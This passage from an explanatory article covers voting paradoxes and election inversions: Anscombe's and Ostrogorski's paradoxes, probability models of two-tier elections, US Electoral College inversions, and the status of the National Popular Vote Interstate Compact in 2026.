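These estimates are probably still too high for most real elections, because the model assumes *party parity*, meaning that neither party has an advantage on the issues. If a large electorate has even a small but consistent lean towards one party's positions, that party will very likely win both the election and every issue.

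Other assumptions can make the strict paradox much more common. Gehrlein and Merlin describe a model in which one party almost always wins every issue but has only an even chance of winning the election. They reject the model as implausible because its voters strongly favour the party's positions, yet are least likely to agree with the party on exactly two of the three issues.

The looser paradox is not rare in either model. Even without a strict paradox, a winning party can easily disagree with most voters on two issues out of three. In Mbih and Valeu's simulations with 99 voters, the frequency of Anscombe's paradox falls from 1.8% with five issues to 0.8% with seven and 0.2% with eleven. The looser Ostrogorski paradox instead becomes more common as the odd number of issues grows, and they conjecture that its frequency approaches 27% or 28%.

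### When some issues matter more than others

All these results treat the issues as equally important. Baharav and colleagues instead give the issues weights, which are either the same for everyone or different for each voter. A voter then supports a package if the decisions they agree with carry more than half the weight.

Even without weights, it is difficult to check whether any other platform would defeat the issue-wise majority. Twenty issues allow more than a million platforms. Baharav and colleagues proved that deciding whether a Condorcet winner exists is *co-NP-hard*, so no method can do it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which remains an open question.

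The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether some platform would be better for all *n* voters than Yes on everything, which computer scientists already know is hard. It then adds *n* − 1 voters who want Yes on everything. A rival platform can now win a majority only if all the original voters prefer it, so a quick way to find a majority winner would also solve the first problem quickly.

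Baharav and colleagues see an advantage if a rival platform is hard to find, because opponents of the issue-wise majority will struggle to find it too. That offers little protection when there are few issues, since with three issues there are only seven rivals to check.

When all voters give the issues the same weights, the issue-wise majority is guaranteed to be a Condorcet winner if the voters' answers meet the *single-switch* condition. This condition holds if the issues can be ordered, with some reworded in the negative if necessary, so that each voter's Yes answers form an unbroken run from either end. For example, left-wing voters might support the first few proposals and right-wing voters the last few. Laffond and Lainé introduced the condition for equally important issues, and Baharav and colleagues extended it to shared weights.

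A computer can check the condition in time proportional to the size of the table. If a table fails, a small part of it is always enough to prove the failure, with either three voters and four issues or four voters and three issues. The four different sets of answers in Anscombe's table are one such pattern. Most large tables of random answers fail the test, so the condition is useful only if voters' opinions follow something like a left–right line.

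When the issue-wise majority lacks support, a compromise may still be possible. In the five-voter example, changing the decision on issue 3 to No gives a package of Yes, Yes and No, which still matches the issue-wise majority on two of the three issues. Four of the five voters support this package, because voters 1, 2, 4 and 5 each agree with two of its decisions.

In *The Price of Majority Support*, Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) studied how much a result has to change to avoid the paradox. When all issues are equally important, there is always a package that agrees with the issue-wise majority on more than half the issues and has at least as many supporters as opponents. Baharav and colleagues proved that when issues differ in importance but all voters weight them the same way, there is always a package with that level of support that agrees with the majority on issues carrying more than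 half the total weight.

This guarantee no longer holds when voters have different weights. Baharav and colleagues give a two-issue example, which works as follows with 21 voters.

| Voters | Issue 1 | Weight on issue 1 | Issue 2 | Weight on issue 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 88% | Yes | 12% |
| 11 | No | about 73% | Yes | about 27% |

If the total weight behind each answer determines the majority on each issue, Yes wins issue 1 by 8.8 to 8.0. But 11 of the 21 voters care most about issue 1 and want No, so they reject any package that includes Yes. A package with majority support can agree with the weighted majority only on issue 2, which has 20% of the average weight. Other weights can bring this share as close to zero as one likes.

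The conflict comes from adding up weights on each issue but counting each voter equally in the final vote. If officials also counted each voter equally on issue 1, No would win by 11 votes to 10, and a majority would support the resulting package.

Wagner's rule still holds when each voter weights the issues individually. The paradox can't occur if the average weighted majority is at least three-quarters. The same proof applies, with shares of weight in place of numbers of issues, because each voter has the same total weight. In the example with 21 voters, the average is only about 62%. To protect the issue-wise majority against every possible rival platform, voters must share the same weights and the majority must be at least three-quarters on every issue. A high average isn't enough, because a rival platform can adopt all the popular decisions and differ only on the close ones.

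## How likely is such a reversal in mathematical models?

Any two-tier system can produce an inversion, but how often depends on how people vote. Mathematicians estimate the frequency by assuming that votes follow a random pattern and calculating what share of the possible results are inversions. They mostly use the two models also used in research on Anscombe's paradox, adapted to two candidates and separate units.

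- In *impartial culture*, or the coin-toss model, every voter tosses a fair coin to choose between the candidates.
- In *impartial anonymous culture*, or the uniform model, candidate A's vote share in each unit is a random number. Every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and the units are independent of each other.

In Miller's example of three districts with three voters each, a candidate who wins two districts but loses the pooled count must get 2, 2 and 0 votes. If each voter chooses by coin toss, a district gives a candidate two votes with probability 3/8 and none with probability 1/8, so this pattern has a probability of 3/8 × 3/8 × 1/8, or 1.8%. The six such patterns have a total probability of 10.5%. In the uniform model, 0, 1, 2 and 3 votes are equally likely in each district, so each pattern has a probability of 1/64 and the total is 9.4%.

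### Three large units

Inversions become more likely as the units grow. With three very large units, Feix and colleagues found a probability of 16.2% in the coin-toss model and 12.5% in the uniform model.

The coin-toss result can be derived geometrically. With many voters, A's lead in each unit follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the three leads, measured in standard deviations.

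1. A wins the first two units and loses the pooled count when *x*₁ > 0, *x*₂ > 0 and *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ < 0.
2. The three leads are the coordinates of a point in space. Independent normal leads favour no direction from the origin, so the probability is the share of all directions that meet these conditions.
3. Each condition holds on one side of a plane through the origin. Together the three planes cut a triangle out of a sphere, with angles of 90°, 54.74° and 54.74°.
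4. The angles of a triangle on a sphere add up to more than 180°, and its area is proportional to the excess. The excess here is 19.47°, compared with 720° for the whole sphere, so the triangle covers 2.7% of it.
5. Multiplying by the six patterns gives 16.2%.

In the simpler uniform model, let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which A's share exceeds one half in the two units A wins, and *c* the amount by which it falls short in the third. An inversion requires *a* + *b* < *c*, and *c* cannot be more than 1/2. The values that meet these conditions form a pyramid of volume 1/6 × (1/2)³ = 1/48, within a cube of volume 1 that contains all possible results. Either candidate can win two units, and the third can be any of the three, so there are six such patterns and the total probability is 6/48, or 12.5%.

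This is a good approximation even when units are not very large. For an odd number *n* of voters in each unit, the exact probability in the uniform model is (*n*² + 2*n* − 3) / [8(*n* + 1)²], which is already 12.4% with 21 voters per unit.

### Why even numbers look safer

| Number of equal units | Coin-toss model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
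| Very many | 20.6% | 16.7% |

The low figures for four units depend on how Feix and colleagues treat ties. They don't count a two-two split, which happens 37.5% of the time, as an inversion, so an inversion occurs only if a side wins three units and still loses the pooled count.

If a coin toss settled the ties, the loser of the pooled count would win half of them. That would add 18.75 percentage points and raise the totals to 22.9% and 20.8%, higher than with three or five units. The effect fades slowly as the number of units grows, and with 100 units about 8% of elections still end in a tie between units.

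### The limit for many units

One formula gives the probability for a large number of equal, independent units. It assumes that neither side has an overall advantage.

1. Let *d* be A's lead in a unit, which is negative if A loses there. A's pooled lead is the sum of these leads. A's lead in units won is a similar sum, with +1 for every win and −1 for every loss.
2. With many units, both sums follow normal distributions. Their correlation, *r*, is the average size of *d*, ignoring its sign, divided by its root mean square (the square root of the average of *d*²).
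3. Two normal variables that are centred on zero and have correlation *r* differ in sign with probability arccos(*r*)/π. This is the probability of an inversion.

In the coin-toss model, *r* is √(2/π), or about 0.80, and the formula gives a probability of 20.6%. In the uniform model, the average lead is 1/4 and the root mean square is 1/√12, so *r* is √3/2 and the probability is exactly 1/6.

Both limits were known before Feix and colleagues estimated them by simulation at about 20.5% and 16.5%. In *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion*, de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues (2018) report that May proved the limit of 1/6 in 1948. They credit the other limit to a 1975 paper by Hinich, Mickelsen and Ordeshook.

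In the formula, *r* falls as the units' leads vary more in size, which makes inversions more likely. If every unit had a lead of the same size, *r* would be 1 and inversions would be impossible, because whoever won more units would also have more votes. Suppose instead that one unit in ten has a lead of 40 points and the rest have leads of 4 points, with each side equally likely to win any unit. Then *r* is about 0.58 and the probability of an inversion rises to 30%. This is an example of Miller's distribution effects.

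### A dispute over the uniform model

In *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis* (2012, first published in 2007), Wilson and Pritchard challenged Feix and colleagues' figures for the uniform model. They used software that computes the volumes of many-sided shapes and got the same results for three and four units, but for five units they got 61/384 (15.9%) instead of 55/384 (14.3%). Their figures rose to 20.4% for seven units and 27.0% for nine, so they doubted that the limit could be near 16.5%.

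A short calculation for five units supports the original figure. Each unit's winning margin, expressed as a fraction of the largest possible margin, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The two sides can divide the units in 2⁵ = 32 ways.

- **Four units to one:** The side with four units loses the pooled count if its four margins add up to less than the other side's single margin. The probability of this is 1/120. Ten of the 32 divisions are of this kind, so they contribute 10/32 × 1/120 = 1/384.
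- **Three units to two:** The side with three units loses if its three margins add up to less than the other two. Replacing each of those two margins by 1 minus itself turns this into the probability that five random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to less than 2, which is (2⁵ − 5)/5! = 27/120. There are 20 such divisions, so they contribute 20/32 × 27/120 = 54/384.

The total is 55/384, or about 14.3%. The same method gives 15.0% for seven units and 15.4% for nine, which fits a slow rise towards 1/6. In *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox*, Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet (2011) explained where the disagreement came from and gave other ways to compute the probability.

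### When one side has a clear lead

The two models mostly generate close elections. In the uniform model with 51 units, the pooled vote share has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, even though a single unit's share can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. When 100 million voters each decide by coin toss, it is 0.005 points.

Feix and colleagues added a systematic lead for one candidate. The coin-toss model can't accommodate this, because if the coin favours A even slightly, A wins every large unit and inversions disappear. They instead used the uniform model, moving and narrowing the range of possible vote shares. For example, A might average 52%, with individual units anywhere from 42% to 62%. A's lead over an even split is then 2 points, and the spread around the average is 10 points. Only the ratio of lead to spread matters, here 0.2.

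With 51 units, the probability of an inversion is about 7% at a ratio of 0.2 and about 1.5% at 0.3, as when A averages 53% and the spread is still 10 points. At the lower ratio, A has a 60% chance of winning each unit and can expect to win about 31. A almost always wins the pooled count, so an inversion usually means that A happened to win 25 units or fewer. That is much rarer at the higher ratio, where A can expect to win about 33.

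This protection depends on having many units. With three units, Feix and colleagues' formula gives a reversal probability of about 13% at both ratios, slightly more than the 12.5% for evenly matched sides. Luck in one or two units can still decide the result.

A lead also offers less protection against inversions when units differ widely. A side that averages 55% is 5 points above half. If every unit is within 10 points of that average, the ratio of lead to spread is 0.5, which is comfortable. If units can be up to 45 points from the average, the ratio is only 0.11, and inversions remain common even with 51 units.

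### When all units lean the same way

In the models so far, A's result in one unit has been independent of the results in the others. De Mouzon and colleagues studied the opposite case with three equal units. They drew a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole country and used it as every voter's probability of supporting A. This is impartial anonymous culture applied to the whole electorate at once.

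The probability of an inversion then falls towards zero as the electorate grows. With *n* voters in each unit, their numerical estimate for large *n* is about 0.131/√*n*. This gives 0.13% with 10,000 voters per unit and 0.013%, or about one election in 7,600, with a million. According to De Mouzon and colleagues, Kazuya Kikuchi proved that the probability also falls to zero for any number of units, whatever their populations and voting weights.

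The reason is that large units all vote almost identically in this model. If each voter has a 53% chance of supporting A, every unit with a million voters will give A very close to 53%, and A will win all of them. An inversion is possible only if the shared probability is extremely close to 50%. The range of probabilities that are close enough shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, and so does the chance that the shared probability falls within it.

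Real countries lie between these cases. National events move opinion everywhere at once, but states and districts also differ in lasting ways. How often inversions occur then depends on how often the national lead is small compared with the differences between states or districts.

### Units of different sizes

Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2003), in *Fair and Efficient Representation of the Citizens in a Federal Union*, extended both models to three units of unequal size with one vote each. If the units contain shares *m*₁, *m*₂ and *m*₃ of the population, the probability of an inversion in the coin-toss model is

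(arccos √*m*₁ + arccos √*m*₂ + arccos √*m*₃)/π − 3/4.

They derived a separate formula for the uniform model. These are some of the results.

| Population shares | Coin-toss model | Uniform model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 16.4% | 14.0% |
| 50%, 40%, 10% | about 18% | 20.4% |
| Almost 50%, almost 50%, tiny | 25% | 25% |

In the last row, the two large units disagree half the time, and the tiny unit then decides the election. Its few voters have almost no effect on the pooled count, so its majority sides with the pooled loser in half of those cases. The probability of a reversal is therefore 25% in either model.

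A unit's size matters more in the uniform model because its typical lead, in votes, is proportional to its population. In the coin-toss model, the typical lead is proportional only to the square root of the population. If one unit has four times as many voters as another, its typical lead is four times as large in the uniform model but only twice as large in the coin-toss model.

Giving larger units more weight can make inversions less common. The 2003 paper simulated the uniform model for five units, the largest with 3.2 times the population of the smallest. Inversions occurred in about 19% of elections when every unit had one vote and in about 16% when weights were roughly proportional to population. They occurred in about 24% when the largest unit had enough weight to decide the election alone.

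Weighting each unit by the square root of its population is a well-known alternative, but Lepelley, Merlin and colleagues found in *Referendum paradox in a federal union with unequal populations* that this doesn't always minimise inversions, even when each voter chooses by tossing a coin. For populations of 68, 16 and 16, for example, the weights are about 8.2, 4 and 4, so the largest unit can outvote the other two together. The probability of an inversion is then 19.1%, compared with 17.9% under equal weights.

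All these calculations treat the units as politically interchangeable. Kaniovski and Zaigraev (2023), in *Probability of Majority Inversion with Three States and Interval Preferences*, instead gave each of three states its own range of possible vote shares. They examined how the probability of a reversal changes with the states' populations and with the variance and bias of their voters' preferences.

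Differences between states can make a reversal almost certain. Suppose three states have equal numbers of voters, and candidate A always gets between 50% and 55% of the vote in two of them and between 20% and 40% in the third. A wins two of the three states, but A's share of the total vote is at most (55 + 55 + 40)/3 = 50%. Apart from exact ties, every election is therefore a reversal.

### How many votes an inversion overrides

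The *majority deficit* measures the size of an inversion, which a probability does not. It is the number of votes by which the pooled winner led, or zero if there was no inversion. In the 2000 US presidential election it was 543,895, Gore's lead over Bush. Beisbart and Bovens (2011), in *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems*, calculated its average over all elections in the coin-toss model, including those with a deficit of zero.

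Their calculation uses the probability that a vote is *decisive*, meaning that changing it would change the result. Let *S* be the sum of this probability over all voters in a two-tier system, and let *S*₀ be the same sum for a pooled count. The average majority deficit is

(*S*₀ − *S*)/2.

The formula follows from the surplus of voters on the winning side over those on the losing side. A voter who tosses a coin agrees with the result half the time by luck, and more often if the vote can be decisive. Adding this up over all voters shows that *S* is the average surplus. In a pooled count, the side with more votes always wins. If that side leads by 100 votes and an inversion occurs, the surplus changes from +100 to −100. This drop of 200 is twice the majority deficit, so the formula divides by two.

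In a two-tier system, a vote is decisive only if it decides its unit and that unit decides the election. With *n* voters in *m* equal units, the probability of this is the product of the probability of deciding a vote among *n*/*m* people and that of deciding a vote among *m* units. Swapping the number of units with the number of voters per unit leaves the product unchanged. For example, 81 voters have an average majority deficit of 0.46 votes whether they form 3 units of 27 or 27 units of 3.

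The deficit is zero if there is only one unit or if every voter is a separate unit, because both arrangements amount to a pooled count. Beisbart and Bovens found that for an odd number of voters, *n*, the average deficit is largest when the number of units is close to √*n*. With 81 voters, the largest average deficit is 0.57 votes, which occurs with 9 units of 9. They proved that the curve of average deficit against number of units is flat at √*n*, but relied on numerical checks and approximations to show that it peaks there.

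Böttcher and Kernell found a similar pattern when each voter has a 50.01% chance of choosing the correct option. For 2,025 voters, a two-tier system was least likely to reach the correct result when the voters were divided into 45 groups of 45.

The square-root rule fails when the number of voters is even. The worst arrangements are two large units or many units of two people, because ties are common in both. With 100 voters, two units of 50 have an average deficit of about 1.2 votes, compared with 0.7 for five units of 20. Beisbart and Bovens showed that breaking ties with a coin toss doesn't change these averages. They recommend an odd number of units when there are only a few.

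For a country the size of the United States, the number of units hardly affects the average deficit once there are more than a few dozen. Using the 2004 presidential election turnout of about 122 million and units that varied moderately in size, Beisbart and Bovens found an average deficit of 880 votes for 51 units and 896 for 435. For the actual states, which are very unequal in size, it was about 1,057.

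These figures undermine one argument for replacing winner-take-all states with congressional districts, that smaller units keep the result closer to the popular vote. In this model, switching to districts would reduce the average deficit because districts are more equal in population, although making the units smaller would by itself slightly increase it.

### Do real voters behave like coin tosses?

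If 122 million people voted by coin toss, the winner's average lead would be less than 9,000 votes. Gore's popular-vote lead in 2000, an unusually close election, was more than 60 times as large. The average deficits of about 900 votes are therefore useful for comparing systems but not for predicting how far behind in the popular vote the winner of a real inversion would be.

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004) tested the coin-toss model directly in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, which criticises measures of voters' influence that make the same assumption. If voters toss coins, the percentage margin in a state should be inversely proportional to the square root of its number of voters, so large states should have much closer elections than small ones. California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont in 2000, so its vote share should vary only about a sixth as much.

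In real elections, margins shrink much less with the number of voters than the coin-toss model predicts. Gelman and colleagues compared the margins in all states in the presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 and fitted a curve in which the margin is proportional to the number of voters raised to some power. The coin-toss model predicts a power of −0.5, but the best fit was −0.16, so margins shrink only slightly as states get larger. The relationship was similarly weak in elections to US state legislatures and both houses of Congress, and in European national elections.

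Their explanation is that voters don't move independently. A recession or a scandal can shift opinion across a whole state, region or country, and adding more voters doesn't average out these swings. To check this, they took presidential results by congressional district and adjusted them so that the national vote was tied in every year. They then assigned the districts to artificial states at random. This removed the national, regional and state swings, and the best-fitting power became −0.49, almost exactly what the coin-toss model predicts.

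The objection is most damaging to the results on inversions when units differ in size, because the coin-toss model then underestimates the leads in large units. A power of −0.16 means that the lead in votes grows with the number of voters to the power of 0.84. This is closer to the uniform model's power of 1 than to the coin-toss model's 0.5, so the uniform model's figures are the better guide for unequal units. They are also the ones that rise most steeply as populations become more unequal.

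When the units are equal, the probability of a reversal is the same whether typical leads are 0.1 points or 10 points, because multiplying every lead by the same number doesn't change who wins either count. The coin-toss figure of 20.6% therefore applies to any large set of equal, independent units whose leads follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Feix and colleagues point out that actual state results are more spread out than in the coin-toss model but less spread out than in the uniform model, and they expect a model between the two to give a similar probability.

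But this probability applies only to evenly matched elections, as Feix and colleagues point out. They note that the models predict about two inversions in ten such contests, and that three of the ten closest US presidential elections between 1824 and 2000 were inversions. Ten elections are too few to distinguish between the models, but they show that a rate of about one in five is plausible for close races. The models also show that inversions can be this common without any lasting advantage for one party. To find out whether a party has such an advantage, researchers need data on where its voters live.

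## How often does the US Electoral College defeat the popular-vote winner?

The United States has held 50 presidential elections since 1828, when voters first chose the electors in almost every state. In four of them, the candidate with the most votes lost.

Americans vote state by state for electors, and the 538 electors then choose the president. Each state has as many electors as it has members of Congress, and Washington DC has three. Every state except Maine and Nebraska gives all its electors to the statewide winner. Those two give two electors to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. A candidate needs 270 electoral votes to win, and if nobody gets that many, the House of Representatives chooses the president.

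### Four inversions and two disputed cases

| Year | Popular-vote winner | Lead in the popular vote | President | Electoral votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1876 | Samuel Tilden | about 250,000 (3.0 points) | Rutherford Hayes | 185–184 |
| 1888 | Grover Cleveland | about 90,000 (0.8 points) | Benjamin Harrison | 233–168 |
| 2000 | Al Gore | 543,895 (0.5 points) | George W. Bush | 271–266 |
| 2016 | Hillary Clinton | 2.9 million (2.1 points) | Donald Trump | 304–227 |

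In all four elections, a Republican defeated a Democrat. Tilden was the only one of the four Democrats to win more than half of all votes. Twenty electoral votes were in dispute in 1876, and a commission voted on party lines, by a bare majority, to give all of them to Hayes. He won the presidency by one electoral vote.

In 2000, Gore received 50,999,897 votes and Bush 50,456,002, according to *Fragility measures for typical cases*. In 2016, Clinton received 65.9 million votes (48.0%) and Trump 63.0 million (45.9%), according to *Independent Relationship of Changes in Death Rates with Changes in US Presidential*. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* reports that Trump won Michigan by 0.22 points, Pennsylvania by 0.72 and Wisconsin by 0.76. He would have lost without those three states' 46 electors.

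Some lists add 1824, when John Quincy Adams became president although Andrew Jackson had more popular votes. Miller calls this a misclassification. Jackson also had more electoral votes than Adams, but not a majority, so the House chose the president. Six of the 24 states didn't hold a popular vote for electors.

Nobody can say for certain who won the popular vote in 1960, because some of Alabama's Democratic electors opposed the party's candidate, John F. Kennedy. Geruso and colleagues cite the political scientist Brian Gaines, who argues that more than 175,000 Alabama votes went to such electors. That is more than Kennedy's national lead, so if those votes are not counted for Kennedy, Richard Nixon won the popular vote and 1960 is a fifth inversion. Geruso and colleagues find the argument compelling, while Miller considers this way of counting Alabama "somewhat implausible".

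### Estimates from uniform swing

Four inversions in 50 elections is a rate of 8%. The rate is much higher in close elections. Miller counts 13 elections up to 2020 with a popular-vote lead of three points or less, and four of them were inversions. Including 2024, the rate is four in 14, or 29%.

These rates rest on very few cases. Miller gets more information from the historical record by using uniform-swing analysis to find the inversion interval of every two-candidate election, including the landslides. In the version that runs to 2008, the intervals average 0.76 points wide, excluding the 1860 counterfactual.

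Miller turns this width into a probability by treating the Democratic share of the vote as a bell curve centred on 50%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Near the peak, each one-point range has a probability of about 6.4%, so a range of 0.76 points has a probability of just under 5%, which is Miller's estimate for any one election.

The chance of an inversion depends on how close elections are as well as on the width of the interval. From 1952 to 2008, the interval averaged only 0.47 points and many elections were lopsided, so the estimate falls to 2.7%. For the six elections from 1988 to 2008, the average interval was even narrower, at 0.43 points, but the elections were much closer, so the estimate rises again to 4.6%.

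The chance of an inversion falls quickly as the popular-vote winner's lead grows.

| Winner's share of the two-party vote | Lead | Chance of losing the election |
|---|---|---|
| Barely over 50% | Almost none | About 50% |
| 50.5% | 1 point | About 25% |
| 51% | 2 points | About 12.5% |
| Over 52% | More than 4 points | Almost zero |

The chance of an inversion starts at one half because the inversion interval always lies on one side of 50%. In a near tie, the party that the interval favours wins whether it is slightly ahead or slightly behind, so a candidate with a tiny lead loses if the interval favours the other party.

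Under uniform swing, the order of the states never changes. In the 2021 update, Miller relaxed this by adding a small random shock to each state's result, with a standard deviation of one point, and simulating the election 64,000 times. Only about a dozen states ever changed winners. But estimating how often inversions should happen also requires knowing how large such shocks usually are.

### Simulating elections that could have happened

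Geruso and colleagues estimated the shocks from past results. In their model, a party's share of the vote in a state is the sum of these parts:

- **The state's average** over all elections in the period.
- **A national shock**, which is the same in every state.
- **Shocks that similar states share**, for example because they are in the same region or have a similar proportion of college graduates. Only some versions of the model include these.
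- **The state's own shock**, which is independent of all the others.

Suppose a state averages 52% for the Republicans. In one simulated election, the national shock is −1.5 points and the state's own shock is +0.8, so the Republican gets 51.3% there and wins all the state's electors. The computer does the same for every other state, then adds up the votes and the electors and checks whether the same candidate won both counts. The researchers simulated 100,000 elections for each version of the model.

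The researchers analyzed three periods separately, 1836–1852, 1872–1888 and 1988–2016, because each had its own stable pair of parties. They left out the Civil War because the set of states changed. They also left the first half of the twentieth century out of their main analysis because each party in turn won a series of landslides, which reveal little about close elections.

Each period has too few elections to show which version of the model is right, so Geruso and colleagues tried many. Their 25 main versions include one based on the 2016 forecasting method of the website FiveThirtyEight, which adds shocks for region, race and education and makes extreme results more likely. Other versions don't assume a particular distribution but build each election from real state results in different years, such as Alabama's from 1836, Arkansas's from 1852 and Connecticut's from 1840. In about 300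 more versions, the researchers set the size of the shocks themselves instead of estimating it.

The popular-vote winner lost about 40% of simulated elections in which their lead was one percentage point or less (up to 1.3 million votes at 2016 turnout), and a little over 30% of those in which it was two points or less. Miller's estimates agree well with these results. In them, the chance of losing falls from 50% with almost no lead to 25% with a one-point lead and 12.5% with a two-point lead. The average chance is therefore somewhat under 40% for leads of up to one point and somewhat under 30% for leads of up to two.

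In the baseline model for 1988–2016, even a Democrat who led the popular vote by three points lost the Electoral College 16% of the time.

Geruso and colleagues also estimate that someone who votes in 15 presidential elections will probably see at least one inversion. Even at Miller's lower rate of just under 5% per election, the chance of seeing one is about 52%. In the 2022 version of the study, they conclude that the country has had few inversions only because it has had few elections, and even fewer close ones.

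### Which party benefits?

In the models of the modern period, Republicans won between 69% and 93% of the inversions, for two reasons. The first is where the parties' voters live. In the baseline model, this let Republicans win about 65% of elections in which the popular vote was almost tied. The second is that Republicans narrowly lost the popular vote more often than Democrats did, which gave them more chances to win through an inversion.

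The second cause makes the record of four inversions for Republicans and none for Democrats look more one-sided than the system was. Miller points out that Republicans won the popular vote only once between 1876 and 1888, and only once between 2000 and 2020. Democrats won it in all the other elections of those years, so they could not have benefited from an inversion.

The two methods give different results for which party had the advantage in the late nineteenth century. Geruso and colleagues find that inversions were more likely to favour Democrats in 1872–1888, although both actual inversions in that period favoured Republicans. Miller finds that the inversion interval favoured Republicans in 14 of 16 elections from 1876 to the mid-twentieth century. Geruso and colleagues' simulations for 1872–1888 draw on only five elections, so they are weaker evidence about which party had the advantage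 than about the overall rate of inversions.

### Why the 40% figure hardly depends on the model

The models differ in how often they predict close elections. In the modern versions, the chance of a lead within one point ranges from 7% to 23%. But once an election is that close, they all give similar chances of an inversion. This held even when the researchers left out the years when inversions really happened. In the about 300 versions with preset shocks, the modern chance of an inversion when the lead was within two points never fell below 30%.

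Geruso and colleagues attribute this to the electoral rules and underlying state data that all the models share. With these shared inputs, the Democrats easily win Washington DC and the Republicans easily win Utah in every version.

It also helps that every model has to give an average inversion chance of 50% when the popular vote is almost tied. If the Republican wins 65% of such elections, then a Republican who is just behind wins through an inversion 65% of the time, and a Democrat who is just behind does so 35% of the time. These two figures add up to 100% in any model, apart from ties among the electors. The models can differ only in how quickly the chance falls as the lead grows.

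A national shock has little effect on the 40% figure, because it moves the popular vote and the state results together. It mostly determines whether the election is close, and the figure applies only to close elections.

### What would change under other rules?

Geruso and colleagues then kept the simulated votes the same and changed how states get and award electors. Removing each state's two Senate-based electors mostly changed which party benefited. In the baseline model, the chance of an inversion when the popular-vote lead was at most one point fell only from 43% to 42%.

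Splitting each state's electors in proportion to its vote had a larger effect, making inversions much rarer overall but not in very close elections. Under this rule, a party with 49.99% of the vote in a state with 25 electors would get 12 of them instead of none. Combining this rule with removing the Senate-based electors made a Democrat who narrowly lost the popular vote more likely to win the presidency than under the current rules.

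Some inversions remained because electors are indivisible. Multiplying the number of electors by 100 removed most of the resulting rounding and made inversions rarer still, but didn't eliminate them. The rest occurred because the share of residents who vote varies widely between states. In recent elections it ranged from about 26% in Nevada to 53% in Maine, and in 1852 from 5% in Alabama to 63% in California.

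These calculations are about the counting rules and are not forecasts, since parties would campaign differently if the rules changed. The same is true of Miller's analysis of a third option, in which every state would award electors by congressional district, as Maine and Nebraska do. This option would have doubled the 2016 inversion interval from 1.5 points to 3.0.

### 2020 and 2024

Neither election since 2016 was an inversion, but 2020 came close. Joe Biden won the popular vote by 4.5 points, or about 7 million votes, but won Wisconsin, the deciding state, by only 0.6 points. If he had done slightly worse everywhere and lost Wisconsin, Georgia and Arizona, each candidate would have had 269 electoral votes, even though Biden would still have led the popular vote by almost four points.

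| Election | Lead in the popular vote | Lead in the deciding state | Range of vote shares that would not have been enough for the Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Clinton, 2.1 points | Wisconsin: Trump, 0.8 points | 50% to 51.5% |
| 2020 | Biden, 4.5 points | Wisconsin: Biden, 0.6 points | 50% to almost 52% |
| 2024 | Trump, 1.5 points | Pennsylvania: Trump, 1.7 points | 50% to 50.1% |

In 2024 Trump won both the popular vote and the Electoral College, and the Republican advantage in the Electoral College almost vanished. Kamala Harris would have needed only about 50.1% of the national two-party vote to win. Trump gained most in states where extra votes won him no electors. Compared with 2020, the margin moved towards him by about nine points in California and ten in New York, both of which he still lost, but by only about three in Pennsylvania.

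Because the advantage shifts between parties, it is a poor guide to the next election. Miller finds that the interval favoured Democrats in nine of the 15 elections from 1952 to 2012. Republicans then had large advantages in 2016 and 2020. The 69% to 93% range from the simulations applies to elections from 1988 to 2016 and may not hold for those after 2024.

### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

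Geruso told the American Economic Association in *Inverted outcomes resulting from the Electoral College system* (2022) that only a national popular vote would rule out inversions, but that it was hard to imagine a political coalition that could introduce one. Abolishing the Electoral College would require a constitutional amendment. The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, which dates from 2006, would keep the Electoral College but make it follow the popular vote.

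1. A state joins by passing a law that promises all its electors to the winner of the national popular vote, whoever wins in the state itself.
2. The promise has no effect until the member states have at least 270 electoral votes. Until then, they award their electors as before.
3. Once the compact is in force, the members' electors are enough to elect the popular-vote winner, whatever the other states do.

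The compact applies to an election only if its members have a majority of electoral votes by 20 July of that year. This threshold protects early members. Without it, a state might give its electors to a candidate its own voters had rejected, and that candidate might still lose.

Eighteen states and Washington DC, with 222 electoral votes, have joined the compact. *Democrats Now Have the Power to Nullify the Electoral College. Here's How* (Greene, 2026) describes all the member states as Democratic-led. Virginia joined in April 2026. The compact is 48 votes short of the 270 it needs, but in the November 2026 elections Democrats won the governorship and both legislative chambers in Pennsylvania, Michigan, Wisconsin, Arizona and Nevada. The campaign group National Popular Vote (2026) points out that these states have 61 electoral votes, which would bring the total to 283 if all five joined.

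If no state outside these five joins, the compact needs four of them, including Pennsylvania (19 electoral votes) and Michigan (15). The other two can be any two of Arizona (11), Wisconsin (10) and Nevada (6).

None of the five has joined yet. Schwartz (2026), in *Democrats’ electoral sweep opens a path to end the Electoral College*, expects that the process could begin when the new legislative sessions open. Lawmakers in all five states have introduced bills to join, according to *Democrats' midterm gains could sideline Electoral College by 2028* (Pantazi, 2026). But Michigan didn't pass one in 2023 or 2024, when Democrats last controlled its government, and Nevada's Democratic governor, Steve Sisolak, vetoed one in 2019.

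The compact would not always help Democrats. If it had covered all 283 votes in 2024, every one of them would have gone to Trump, including California's 54.

### Objections to the compact

The main legal objection to the National Popular Vote compact is that the Constitution requires Congress to approve compacts between states. The law professor Derek Muller argues that the compact would be unconstitutional without that approval. Supporters reply that the Constitution lets each state appoint its electors "in such Manner as the Legislature thereof may direct". They add that the Supreme Court has generally required approval only for compacts that increase the states' power at the federal government's expense. The Court has never ruled on a compact about presidential electors, so a legal challenge is likely if this one reaches 270 electoral votes.

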